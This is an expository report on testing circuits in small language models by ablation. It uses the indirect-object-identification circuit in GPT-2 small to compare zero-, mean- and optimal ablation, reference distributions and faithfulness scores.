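# Testing circuits in small language models by mean-ablation

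## Circuits in language models and what it means to ablate part of one

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a score to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain those scores by reverse-engineering the network's computation. They usually pick one behaviour that the model shows reliably and look for the small part of the network that produces it, which they call a circuit. To check that they have found the right part, they commonly use ablation, which means switching off some of the network while it runs and seeing whether the behaviour persists.

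A much-studied example is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, investigated how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, does this. They generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. They chose the task partly because a short procedure solves it: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), remove any that occurs twice, and give the one that remains. Correct answers alone don't show whether the network follows a procedure like this, so finding out requires examining its internal computation.

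### The transformer as a computational graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2 small, and each layer adds two things to it: the output of an attention block and the output of a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update, with normalisation left out, as

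h^l = h^(l−1) + a^l + f^l

where h^l is the vector for one token after layer l, a^l is the attention output and f^l the MLP output. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it.

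Each attention block in GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads. At each position in the text, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, takes a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Heads are the only components that move information between positions. The model makes its prediction at the last word of the IOI prompt, so some head has to carry "Mary" there from the start of the sentence. Code usually stacks the results from all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is mathematically equivalent to running each head separately and adding up the outputs, so one head can be removed without changing the others in its layer.

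An MLP works on each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a non-linear function. Before each block, and once more at the end, a normalisation layer subtracts the vector's mean and divides by a measure of its spread. This complicates ablation because the divisor depends on the whole vector, so removing one component slightly rescales the contributions of all the others. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) warn in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that where two heads do similar work, this rescaling can mask the importance of each. Finally, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

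We can draw the model as a graph in which each node is a unit of computation, such as a head, a neuron or a whole MLP layer, and each edge is a connection through which one node feeds another. Each component takes as input the sum of all earlier components' outputs, so a head in layer 2 has edges to heads in layer 9 as well as to those in layer 3. Elhage and colleagues express the strength of an edge as "virtual weights", the product of the earlier component's output matrix and the later component's input matrix.

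*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes three equally correct ways to draw the same network as a graph. In the plain residual graph, a change to a node reaches everything downstream of it. A "factorised" graph gives every pair of components its own edge, so an experimenter can change what one head receives from another without changing what other components receive from it. A third graph separates every complete path from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so experiments on it are often impractical.

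A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that someone claims carries out a specified behaviour. Miller and colleagues include a similar reservation in their definition. The complement is everything in the chosen graph that is not in the circuit. Wang and colleagues proposed an IOI circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which perform the main steps. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where they make the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name-mover heads then copy the name they attend to most, "Mary", into the prediction. The other classes provide input to these heads, counteract them or act as backups for them.

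The circuit's relative size depends on what is counted. Its 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. But a head may matter at one word of the sentence and not at the others, so Wang and colleagues treated each pairing of a head with a token position as a separate node, and by that count the circuit is 1.1% of the whole. They left the MLPs, the normalisation layers and the embeddings out of their graph and kept them running throughout, so the complement consists only of attention heads. The task still depended on the MLPs, since the model could no longer do it when the team knocked out all of those after the first layer. The phrase "everything outside the circuit" therefore covers only the components that a study includes in its graph.

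### Ablation as an intervention

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, discards the activation that the component has just computed, puts another value in its place and lets the run continue. Everything downstream then works from the replacement. The model's weights stay as they were and no retraining takes place. Miller and colleagues write the ablation of everything outside a circuit C as

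F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)), for every a ∉ C

where M is the model, x the prompt, a an internal activation and ã its replacement. The replacement may be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from one other prompt.

The "do" comes from causal inference, where it means setting a quantity rather than observing it. Suppose a researcher collected the prompts on which some head produces a weak output, and found that the model did badly on them. The head might be the cause, but those prompts may also be harder. An intervention changes only the head's output and keeps the prompt and everything upstream of the head the same, so any difference in the logits is an effect of that change. "Causal ablation" means ablation interpreted as an intervention.

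The formula also makes it possible to run a circuit, which cannot run on its own because its nodes need input from nodes outside it. Once those outside nodes have fixed or substituted values, the circuit becomes a function C(x) that takes a prompt and returns logits, as the full model M(x) does, so a researcher can score both on the same prompts. Wang and colleagues defined C(x) this way in 2022, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses essentially the same definition for circuits made of individual neurons. For circuits made of edges, *MechRL* (2026), which trains a program to find circuits in GPT-2 small, overwrites every edge outside the circuit with its value from a run on an altered prompt. In each case C(x) depends on the replacement values as well as the circuit, so two researchers who choose the same subgraph but different values for ã are testing different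 functions.

### Scoring the behaviour: logit difference

To score a run, the researcher needs a number that measures the behaviour. For IOI the usual one is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct token minus its score for a chosen wrong one:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A positive logit difference means that the model prefers "Mary", a negative one means that it prefers "John", and zero means that it has no preference. Softmax makes probabilities proportional to the exponential of the logits, so the difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts in the intact GPT-2 small. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They took these averages over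 the task distribution, the set of prompts on which they measured the behaviour.

The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, since a sentence like this can also continue with words that are not names. This is one reason to prefer the logit difference. A component that raises the logits of all names equally makes "Mary" more probable without favoring it over "John", and the subtraction cancels this effect. Rai and colleagues recommend the logit difference for this reason, and add that plain probability can miss components that suppress the right answer. However, if an ablation lowers the logits of both names by the same amount, the logit difference does not change, even if the model's top prediction is now an unrelated word.

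### Two tests, and two meanings of "faithful"

In the sufficiency test, the researcher ablates the circuit's complement and leaves the circuit running. If the model still shows the behaviour, the circuit can produce it without any prompt-specific information from the rest of the graph. The result is usually a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the ablated model matches the full model on the chosen metric. One common version is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers.

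In the necessity test, the researcher instead ablates the circuit, leaves the rest of the model running and checks that the behaviour fails. If the behaviour persists, other components can also produce it, whether or not they normally do. This test has to be a separate experiment because, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) notes, faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, not how much the intact model depends on it.

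Papers use different terms for the second test. *Slaying the Hydra* calls its measure "kill". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats necessity and completeness as the same property and measures the model's accuracy when only the circuit's complement is left. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also uses "completeness" for the effect of ablating the circuit. Wang and colleagues had earlier used the word for a stricter condition, that the circuit contains all the nodes the model uses for the task, and it has that meaning below.

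"Faithful" has two senses that are easy to confuse. *MechRL* calls a circuit faithful if patching away the rest of the model barely changes the prediction, which is a claim about a score. This report uses the other sense, in which a faithful circuit reflects what the intact model computes. Miller and colleagues distinguish the two. They want explanations that reflect the model's underlying reasoning, and they measure "fidelity", the similarity between the outputs of the ablated model and the full one.

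In a toy case from Wang and colleagues, a model has two identical sub-circuits that run side by side, and its answer is right if either one succeeds. A researcher who finds only one of them and ablates everything else will get a perfect faithfulness score, even though the circuit leaves out half of the intact model's mechanism. A high score is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a circuit is faithful in the fuller sense.

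### Where the practice came from, and why the models are small

Before anyone spoke of circuits in language models, researchers removed attention heads mostly to find out how many a model could do without. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) took a translation model with 96 heads in its encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, and set the heads' outputs to zero one at a time. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and half of those improved it. The other 88 heads may still have contributed, since the 95 heads left in place could have compensated for each removal. When the researchers removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, quality stayed about the same until roughly 20% were gone and then dropped sharply.

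Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used pruning, a search that learns which components a model can lose with little effect on performance. They removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model, and its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, fell by 0.15 points. The heads with recognisable linguistic roles were pruned last, which suggested that ablation might help locate functions as well as save computation.

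Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations to study induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that came after it, which makes a name easier to complete the second time it appears in a text. In small models built only from attention layers, almost all of the improvement in prediction from having more context appeared to depend on these heads. The team considered the same evidence only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and they had no ablations for their full-scale models, which went up to 13 billion parameters. Later in 2022, the IOI paper combined a named behaviour, a circuit with a role for each class of heads, and a set of numerical tests for the whole circuit.

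This work has stayed with small models partly because ablation takes so much computation. Olsson and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to ablate every head once grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model ten times larger needs about 21 times as much. Testing combinations of heads adds to this. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and Wang and colleagues had to sample from them even in GPT-2 small.

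Researchers also use small models because a person has to be able to understand the result. Elhage and colleagues began with attention-only models of at most two layers, when GPT-3 had 96, because they could work through the mathematics almost completely. GPT-2 small is still in use in 2026, and some researchers now train small models with most of their weights at zero to make the circuits easier to follow. But findings from small models may not hold in larger ones. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that acted directly on the logits, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names.

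## Choosing the value that replaces an ablated activation

Every ablation test requires choosing a value to replace the component's output, because the downstream nodes still take an input. Even deleting an attention head is equivalent to adding a vector of zeros to the residual stream in place of the head's output. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates each circuit together with a stated rule for where the replacement values come from. The usual rules remove different amounts of a component's contribution, so a component can appear to matter under one rule but not under another.

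### Four replacement rules

With a(x) for a component's activation on prompt x and ã for its replacement, the four rules are:

- zero-ablation: ã = 0
- mean-ablation: ã = E[a(x′)], with x′ drawn from a reference distribution
- Gaussian noise: ã = a(x) + z, with z drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²)
- optimal ablation: ã = a*, the constant c that minimises E[L(M(x | do(a = c)), M(x))], with x drawn from the task distribution

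E stands for an average, and L for a loss that measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the intact model's. The reference distribution is the set of inputs over which the researcher takes the mean, and it need not be the task distribution. (A fifth rule, resample ablation, borrows the activation from a run on another input and belongs with the stricter tests described later.)

Zero-ablation, mean-ablation and optimal ablation all replace the activation with a constant, which removes everything the component computed about the current prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls an ablation "total" when the replacement is independent of the prompt. Adding noise is only a partial ablation, because the original activation a(x) is still in the sum.

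Li and Janson's experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, show the difference. The prompts were of the form "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Earlier work had hidden the subject by adding noise to its token embeddings, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. This lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%. When Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with a learned constant, the probability fell to 8.7%. A likely reason is that the noise did not fully erase the subject. An embedding in this model has more than a thousand entries, and a signal that is faint in each may still be recoverable from all of them together.

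To ablate a single attention head, the replacement value has to go in before the matrix multiplication that mixes the heads together. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes the easy mistake of overwriting a slice of the attention block's output instead. The multiplication has already mixed the heads by then, so this changes an arbitrary slice of their combined output. Li and Janson insert their replacement before the multiplication, which also ensures that a learned constant can only write to the parts of the residual stream that the head itself can reach.

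### Why optimal ablation never costs more than zero or the mean

Optimal ablation measures a component's importance by how well the model could have done on the task without it. If two constants both withhold all information about the prompt, but the model does worse with one of them, the missing information cannot explain the extra damage. Li and Janson conclude that a fair measure uses the constant that does the least damage.

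The guarantee follows in one step. Let g(c) be the average loss when the component always outputs c, and let μ be its mean. Since a* is the constant with the lowest average loss,

g(a*) ≤ g(0) and g(a*) ≤ g(μ)

Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can give a lower loss than a*, the constant that minimises it. Nor can a replacement drawn at random, if the draw is independent of the prompt, because an average of g over several values cannot be lower than the smallest value of g. Gaussian noise can give a lower loss than any constant, because the model hardly changes when σ is very small.

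The inequality holds for one component, one set of prompts and one loss. Li and Janson use the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A constant that minimises it may not give the highest logit difference. The guarantee also applies only to the true minimum, for which there is no formula. In practice, researchers start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 such steps and ends early if the loss on held-out prompts stops improving.

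Li and Janson use the inequality to separate two kinds of damage. "Deletion" is the loss of information that later nodes needed. "Spoofing" is the harm the replacement does by giving later nodes misleading information, or a combination of signals that did not occur in training. Suppose a model has only two possible inputs, and one component encodes which one it received. Without that information, a sensible model would give each answer a probability of one half, for a moderate loss of log 2. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of one and the loss is infinite, even though the component carried the same information in both cases.

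Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small in turn on the indirect object identification task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero-ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean-ablation. By their argument, spoofing accounted for about two thirds of a typical component's loss under mean-ablation and nearly nine tenths of its loss under zero-ablation.

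### The case for the mean over zero

Mean-ablation is the usual choice in circuit work, for reasons that go back to the IOI paper. Wang and colleagues objected to zero-ablation because zero is an arbitrary value. Nothing in training makes a head output zero when it has no information to add. A head may output roughly the same large vector on every prompt, with small variations, and later nodes may rely on that average as if it were a fixed bias term. Setting the head's output to zero removes the bias along with the information. Wang and colleagues also found that zero-ablation gave noisy results in practice, and suggested this as the reason.

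We can split any activation into two parts:

a(x) = μ + (a(x) − μ)

An activation is the sum of its mean over many prompts and a deviation from that mean, which varies by prompt. Zero-ablation removes both parts, while mean-ablation removes only the deviation. For example, if a head always outputs some name and the prompt determines which one, mean-ablation keeps the information that a name belongs at that position but removes the information about which name.

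A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a model's output is

t · ReLU(h − 4)

where t is +1 or −1 and carries the answer to the task, and h is another activation that varies around 5. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. On a typical prompt h − 4 is about 1, so the output is about t. The activation h holds no information about the answer, but it keeps a gate open through which the answer passes.

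If a researcher sets h to zero, ReLU(−4) is 0, so the output is 0 whatever t is. This removes the behaviour, and h looks essential to computing the answer. If the researcher sets h to its mean instead, the output is exactly t. It has the right sign on every prompt and loses only the small variations in size. Mean-ablation therefore gives the right result here if the researcher wants to know which components carry the answer.

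Experiments on real models can run into the same ambiguity. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed groups of roughly five to ten heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. When they zeroed heads from a circuit for trivia questions, the model's score on mathematics competition problems fell from 66.2 to 0. Those heads may contribute something specific to mathematics, or later layers may need the heads' usual output to work at all. Zero-ablation alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

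### Where the mean fails

Mean-ablation can also mislead because a component may never output its mean. Suppose h is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the next node computes |h|. The result is 1 on every prompt, so the sign of h has no effect downstream. But the mean of h is 0, so mean-ablation changes the node's output to 0 on every prompt. This makes h look important for the information it carries, even though the next node uses none of it.

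The table gives the average squared error that each method causes in each of the two examples. For the first example, we assume that h is equally likely to be 4.5 or 5.5.

| Example | Zero | Mean | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: t · ReLU(h − 4) | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25, at h = 5 |
| Absolute value of h | 1 | 1 | 0, at h = 1 or −1 |

Li and Janson give the general rule behind these numbers. If the loss is squared error and everything downstream is linear in the activation, the mean is the best constant. The gate meets this condition because ReLU is a straight line over the values that h takes. The absolute value does not meet it, because it bends at the mean. When the downstream computation is non-linear, the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice. For example, if the next node computed 100|h|, the output would be wrong by 100.

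Neurons of this kind occur in practice. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), plotted how often attention neurons take each value. Most had a single peak at zero, but a minority were centred elsewhere, and one in the language model RoBERTa had two peaks, neither at zero. The mean of such a neuron can fall between the peaks, at a value it seldom takes. They proposed peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's value with its most common value instead of its mean. Resample ablation also avoids the problem in the absolute-value example, since it uses only values that h actually takes. Advocates of a test called causal scrubbing have further objections to the mean.

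Optimal ablation has drawbacks as a replacement for the mean. The best constants depend on which other components are ablated, so a search that tries thousands of candidate circuits would have to learn new constants for each one. Li and Janson call this intractable for two common search methods. They also acknowledge that a constant chosen to keep the loss low may activate mechanisms that the intact model does not use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. This argument is weaker for GPT-2 small, whose IOI circuit includes backup heads. The mean is easier to defend as a default because it needs no training and has not been tuned to make the circuit succeed.

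### The mean of what? Choosing the reference distribution

The split into constant and varying parts depends on which inputs the researcher averages over. A feature that is constant over one set of prompts may vary over another, so a description of a mean-ablation experiment is incomplete without the reference distribution.

Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves, which Wang and colleagues did not do, would preserve the signal from the duplicate-token heads, because a name occurs twice in every IOI prompt. An ablated duplicate-token head would still output that signal, giving the circuit part of the answer that the ablation was meant to remove.

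"Interpretability in the Wild" uses a second set of prompts generated from the same templates, but with three different names instead of two names, one of them repeated. A prompt in this set might read "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name is repeated and no single completion is right. The mean activation over these prompts therefore contains neither the signal that a name is repeated nor any particular name.

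The researchers also took a separate mean for each head at each token position within each template. The fifth word may be a name in one template and a verb in another, so a mean across all templates would blur the grammatical information they wanted to preserve. With one mean per template and position, an ablated head at a verb still outputs its usual value for that verb.

The other extreme is to average the activation over all the model's training text, or a large sample of it. Hardly anything about IOI is constant over such text, so this mean keeps only the component's general bias. Replacing the activation with it removes information about the template, the grammatical role of the word and the expectation that a name comes next.

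| Replacement | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over IOI prompts | Grammar, the expectation of a name, the fact that a name is repeated | Which names appear |
| Mean over three-name prompts, per template and position | Grammar, the expectation of a name | Which names appear, the repetition |
| Mean over all pretraining text | The component's general bias | Nearly everything specific to the prompt or the task |
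| Zero | Nothing | The general bias as well |

A circuit test is easier to pass when ablated activations are replaced with their mean over three-name prompts than with their mean over general text. With the three-name mean, the ablated heads still supply the information that the prompt has this form and needs a name. With the general-text mean, the circuit and any other components left running have to supply that information. Both tests are valid, but a high score with the three-name mean supports only the narrower claim that the circuit picks the right name when given that context.

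Other studies of the same task chose differently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) took means over altered IOI prompts in which the two names had swapped roles. These prompts still repeat a name, so their mean should preserve the repetition signal that Wang and colleagues deliberately removed. Li and Janson used the term mean-ablation for replacement with the mean over the IOI prompts themselves, and separately reported results for the mean over prompts with random distinct names. The two means gave similar results for single components. At the median, the optimal loss was 33.0% of the loss with the first mean and 31.7% of the loss with the second. When only one component is ablated, the rest of the model can still provide the repetition signal, so this similarity is weak evidence about a test that ablates a hundred heads together.

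Prompts of unequal length create another problem. If only the longest prompt in the set reaches the twentieth token, the mean at that position is that prompt's own activation, so ablating the component there removes nothing. Li and Janson dealt with this by using a single pooled mean for every position from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Of the examples in this section, the results of replacing activations with zero and with the mean differ most in a 2026 forum post by a hobbyist with one consumer graphics card. The hobbyist trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2.6 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. One feature responded to the second occurrence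 of a repeated word or phrase. The hobbyist then ablated the attention heads in the same layer one at a time to find which ones caused this response.

Zeroing head 3's output cut the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested a circuit of one head and one feature. Replacing the output with its mean instead raised the activation by 7%. Mean-ablation did not support the circuit, since no head in the layer changed the feature's activation by more than about 14%. The author's explanation is that zeroing made the model behave unpredictably because no head had output exactly zero during training. The two methods did agree on head 6, where each reduced a different feature's activation by about 30%.

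The finding covers one model and one layer, and was tested on artificial prompts rather than natural text. The qualitative result held for three autoencoders trained from different random seeds, but the effect sizes come from a single run, and the author did not try resample ablation. The mean-ablation result would also fit either a feature to which many heads each contribute a little or one with backup heads, any one of which is enough on its own.

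The reference distribution raises another doubt. The author averaged the head's output over the same artificial prompts, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3 signals "this has occurred before" on all of them, its mean output may retain some of that signal, just as a mean over IOI prompts would have retained the duplicate signal. The result undermines the claim that zero-ablation seemed to support, but it does not show that head 3 has no effect on the feature. Using a mean over prompts without repetitions would help to determine whether it has one.

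Pochinkov and his co-authors made a broader comparison by ablating random attention neurons in steps of 10% and measuring how often each model still made the right prediction. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, with half of the neurons ablated. OPT and Mistral predict the next token, RoBERTa fills in missing words, and ViT classifies images.

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampled from random input |
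|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0 to 29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9 to 27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1 to 24.8 |
| ViT Base | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

The mean did slightly better than zero in the three language models, but in OPT and RoBERTa the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. With 90% of the neurons ablated, zero did better than both the mean and the peak in RoBERTa. The researchers expected zero and the mean to be close because most attention neurons centre on zero. Their resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, so the poor results in the last column do not apply to resampling from a well-matched prompt. Because they chose neurons at random and scored general accuracy, the experiment measures overall damage to a model, not whether a test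 identifies the right circuit.

Several other studies have found that the choice makes little difference. Li and Subramani ablated the circuits for six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, first with zero and then with the mean. When the circuits consisted of heads and whole MLP layers, the drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80, depending on how the researchers found the circuits. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points with zero and 36.3 with the mean, and that this difference was within the spread between samples.

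*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found no difference between three replacement values. In its task, a model is given additions whose answers are all one too high and has to continue the pattern. The researchers ablated the heads they held responsible for the extra one, using zero, a mean over 100 ordinary additions, or the value from a matching ordinary addition. All three reduced accuracy on the altered task to 0% and restored ordinary addition to 100%.

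*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests that the choice between zero and the mean matters little in some models because their average activation is close to zero, so the two methods insert nearly the same value. The study ablated small sets of units in seven models and compared the effects of the two methods on grammatical judgements. In five of the models, the average activation was within about a ten-thousandth of zero, and the effects of the two methods had correlations between 0.988 and 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often differ significantly from zero. The study used one average over all units in all layers instead of a separate mean for each unit, so these figures do not directly test mean-ablation as circuit researchers practise it, but they fit the argument about bias.

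Much circuit work uses GPT-2 small, and Li and Janson's results suggest that the choice of replacement value affects which of its components look important. They ranked the components by the loss from each type of ablation, then compared these rankings with one obtained by inserting values from a matched prompt with different names. The rank correlation with that ranking was 0.590 for zero-ablation, 0.825 for mean-ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation. Agreement between zero-ablation and mean-ablation in newer and larger models is therefore weak evidence that they will agree in GPT-2 small.

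The choice of replacement value can also affect the two main tests differently. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) studies how Llama models adapt to languages with little training data. Ablating the selected heads damaged performance under both zero- and mean-ablation, but the scores for keeping only the selected heads varied more under zero-ablation. The paper notes that a high score on this second test does not necessarily mean that the selected heads are the right ones, because it can also come from redundancy or from removing heads that had been interfering with the task.

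### When zero is the right choice

Zero-ablation is appropriate when the researcher also wants to know how the model produces the constant part. In the gate example, if the goal is to find everything the output needs, including whatever keeps the gate open, then h belongs in the circuit. Zero-ablation shows this, while mean-ablation hides it by supplying the 5 itself.

For IOI, the corresponding question is how the model predicts that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. With the mean over three-name prompts, the task is to choose the right name, given that a name comes next. With zero-ablation, the circuit also has to establish that a name comes next, because the ablated heads no longer contribute that information. We should therefore expect zero-ablation to give a larger circuit, and a component that appears only in that circuit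 may help the model predict a name without helping it choose between Mary and John.

A researcher can sometimes answer the same question with less damage by using a mean over general text. This removes the expectation of a name but keeps each component's general bias, so later nodes are less likely to fail simply because an input is far outside its normal range. Zero-ablation is needed only if the researcher also wants to explain the general bias.

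Zero is less arbitrary for networks trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero so that the network learns to work without them. Li and Janson point out that a zero from a component in such a network can signal that no information is available, so zero-ablation measures deletion more accurately. But dropout also encourages several components to perform the same function, so ablating any one of them may have little effect even when the intact model uses it.

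## Ablating everything outside the circuit

Once researchers have chosen a replacement value, they can run the sufficiency test, which ablates the complement and leaves the circuit running.

### The procedure

1. Fix the graph, the circuit and the task distribution. The graph determines which nodes the test can ablate, and the circuit determines which of them it spares.
2. Cache the means. Run the intact model over the reference distribution and store each node's average activation, with a separate average for each token position if the circuit treats positions as separate nodes.
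3. Run the test prompts with the complement ablated. Whenever the run reaches a node outside the circuit, overwrite its activation with the stored mean.
4. Score the output, usually by the logit difference averaged over the prompts.
5. Score the same prompts on the intact model M, and again with every node in the graph ablated. The second run amounts to testing an empty circuit, written ∅.

In step 3, each node in the circuit recomputes its activation from its current inputs, many of which are now means, instead of reusing its activation from an intact run. In the IOI test, a name-mover head still receives a real signal from the S-inhibition heads, but only an average from the earlier heads outside the circuit. If it normally depends on one of those outside heads to find "Mary", it will attend to the wrong word and the score will fall. A low score can therefore be a sign that the circuit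 is missing something.

For a circuit made of edges, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, set the input of each node v to

Σ [i_e · z_u + (1 − i_e) · z′_u]

The sum runs over every edge e from an earlier node u to v. The switch i_e is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, z_u is the output of u in the current run, and z′_u is its replacement. The model is intact when every switch is 1 and fully ablated when every switch is 0. Hanna and colleagues took their replacements from an altered prompt, but they expected mean outputs to give similar results.

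An edge test also depends on whether the edges connect. A node with no incoming edges in the circuit receives only replacement values, so it can't pass on any information about the prompt. Hanna and colleagues deleted such nodes, along with any whose output led nowhere, from circuits that a fast gradient-based method had found for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. When the method selected 100 or 200 edges, the deletions left no circuit. The method had estimated the importance of each edge separately, and the edges it selected did not form a path from the input to the output.

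### Formulas for the faithfulness score

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C is left running, and let m stand for any metric that the researcher has averaged over the prompts. Five scores are in use:

- the gap: |F(M) − F(C)|
- the share recovered: F(C) / F(M)
- the normalised score: (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))
- the KL divergence: Σ p_M(t) · log(p_M(t) / p_C(t)), summed over all tokens t and averaged over the prompts
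- the task cross-entropy: −log p_C(correct token), averaged over the prompts

Here p_M and p_C are the probabilities that the intact model and the circuit give to the next token. Lower values are better for the gap, the KL divergence and the cross-entropy, and the other two metrics are best at 1.

Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4.0, the circuit has 3.4, and the model with everything ablated has 1.0. The gap between the intact model and the circuit is 0.6, and the circuit recovers 3.4 / 4.0, or 85%, of the logit difference. The normalised score is (3.4 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 2.4 / 3.0, or 80%. It is lower because it subtracts the logit difference of 1.0 that remains with no circuit. This remainder may come from stored means that still favour the right answer, or partly from components outside the graph. An empty circuit would recover 25% without normalisation, but its normalised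 score is correctly 0.

The replacement values affect the normalised score through both m(∅) and m(C). *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which compares circuits in models that take both text and images, ablates with activations from a second prompt that has a different answer. With everything ablated, the model may then favour that answer as strongly as it originally favoured the right one. If m(∅) were −4.0 in the example above and the circuit still reached 3.4, the score would rise from 0.80 to 7.4 / 8.0, or 0.925, with no change in the circuit's output.

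The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* averages the numerator and the denominator over the prompts and then divides. *Same Task, Different Circuits* divides for each prompt and then averages the ratios, which gives great weight to prompts where ablating everything changes little. For example, if the full model exceeds the fully ablated one by 4.0 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit exceeds it by 3.6 and 0.3, the first method gives 0.95 and the second gives 1.95, the average of 0.9 and 3.0. However, the first method lets a shortfall on one prompt cancel an excess on another.

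The KL divergence avoids this cancellation because it is never negative on any prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses it as its faithfulness score, measured at the last token. The KL divergence compares the whole distribution, including tokens that have nothing to do with the task, so it is a stricter measure of similarity but less specific to the behaviour. GPT-2 small gives about half its probability on IOI prompts to tokens other than the correct name, so a circuit that chose between Mary and John exactly as the model does could still have a large KL divergence.

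Task cross-entropy measures how well the circuit does the task but doesn't compare it with the model, so a researcher also has to compute the model's own cross-entropy. Suppose the intact model gives the correct name a probability of 49% on some prompt, and the circuit gives it 60%. The cross-entropy falls from 0.71 to 0.51, an improvement, but the KL divergence is above zero because the circuit's predictions differ from the model's.

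Studies don't share a single threshold for how well a circuit must perform. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges that recovered at least 85% of performance on the normalised score.

### Scores above 1

A circuit can also do better than the model it comes from. Suppose some heads in the example lower the score for the right answer, and the researcher leaves them out of the circuit. Ablating them removes this effect, and the logit difference might rise to 4.6. The normalised score would then be 3.6 / 3.0, or 1.2.

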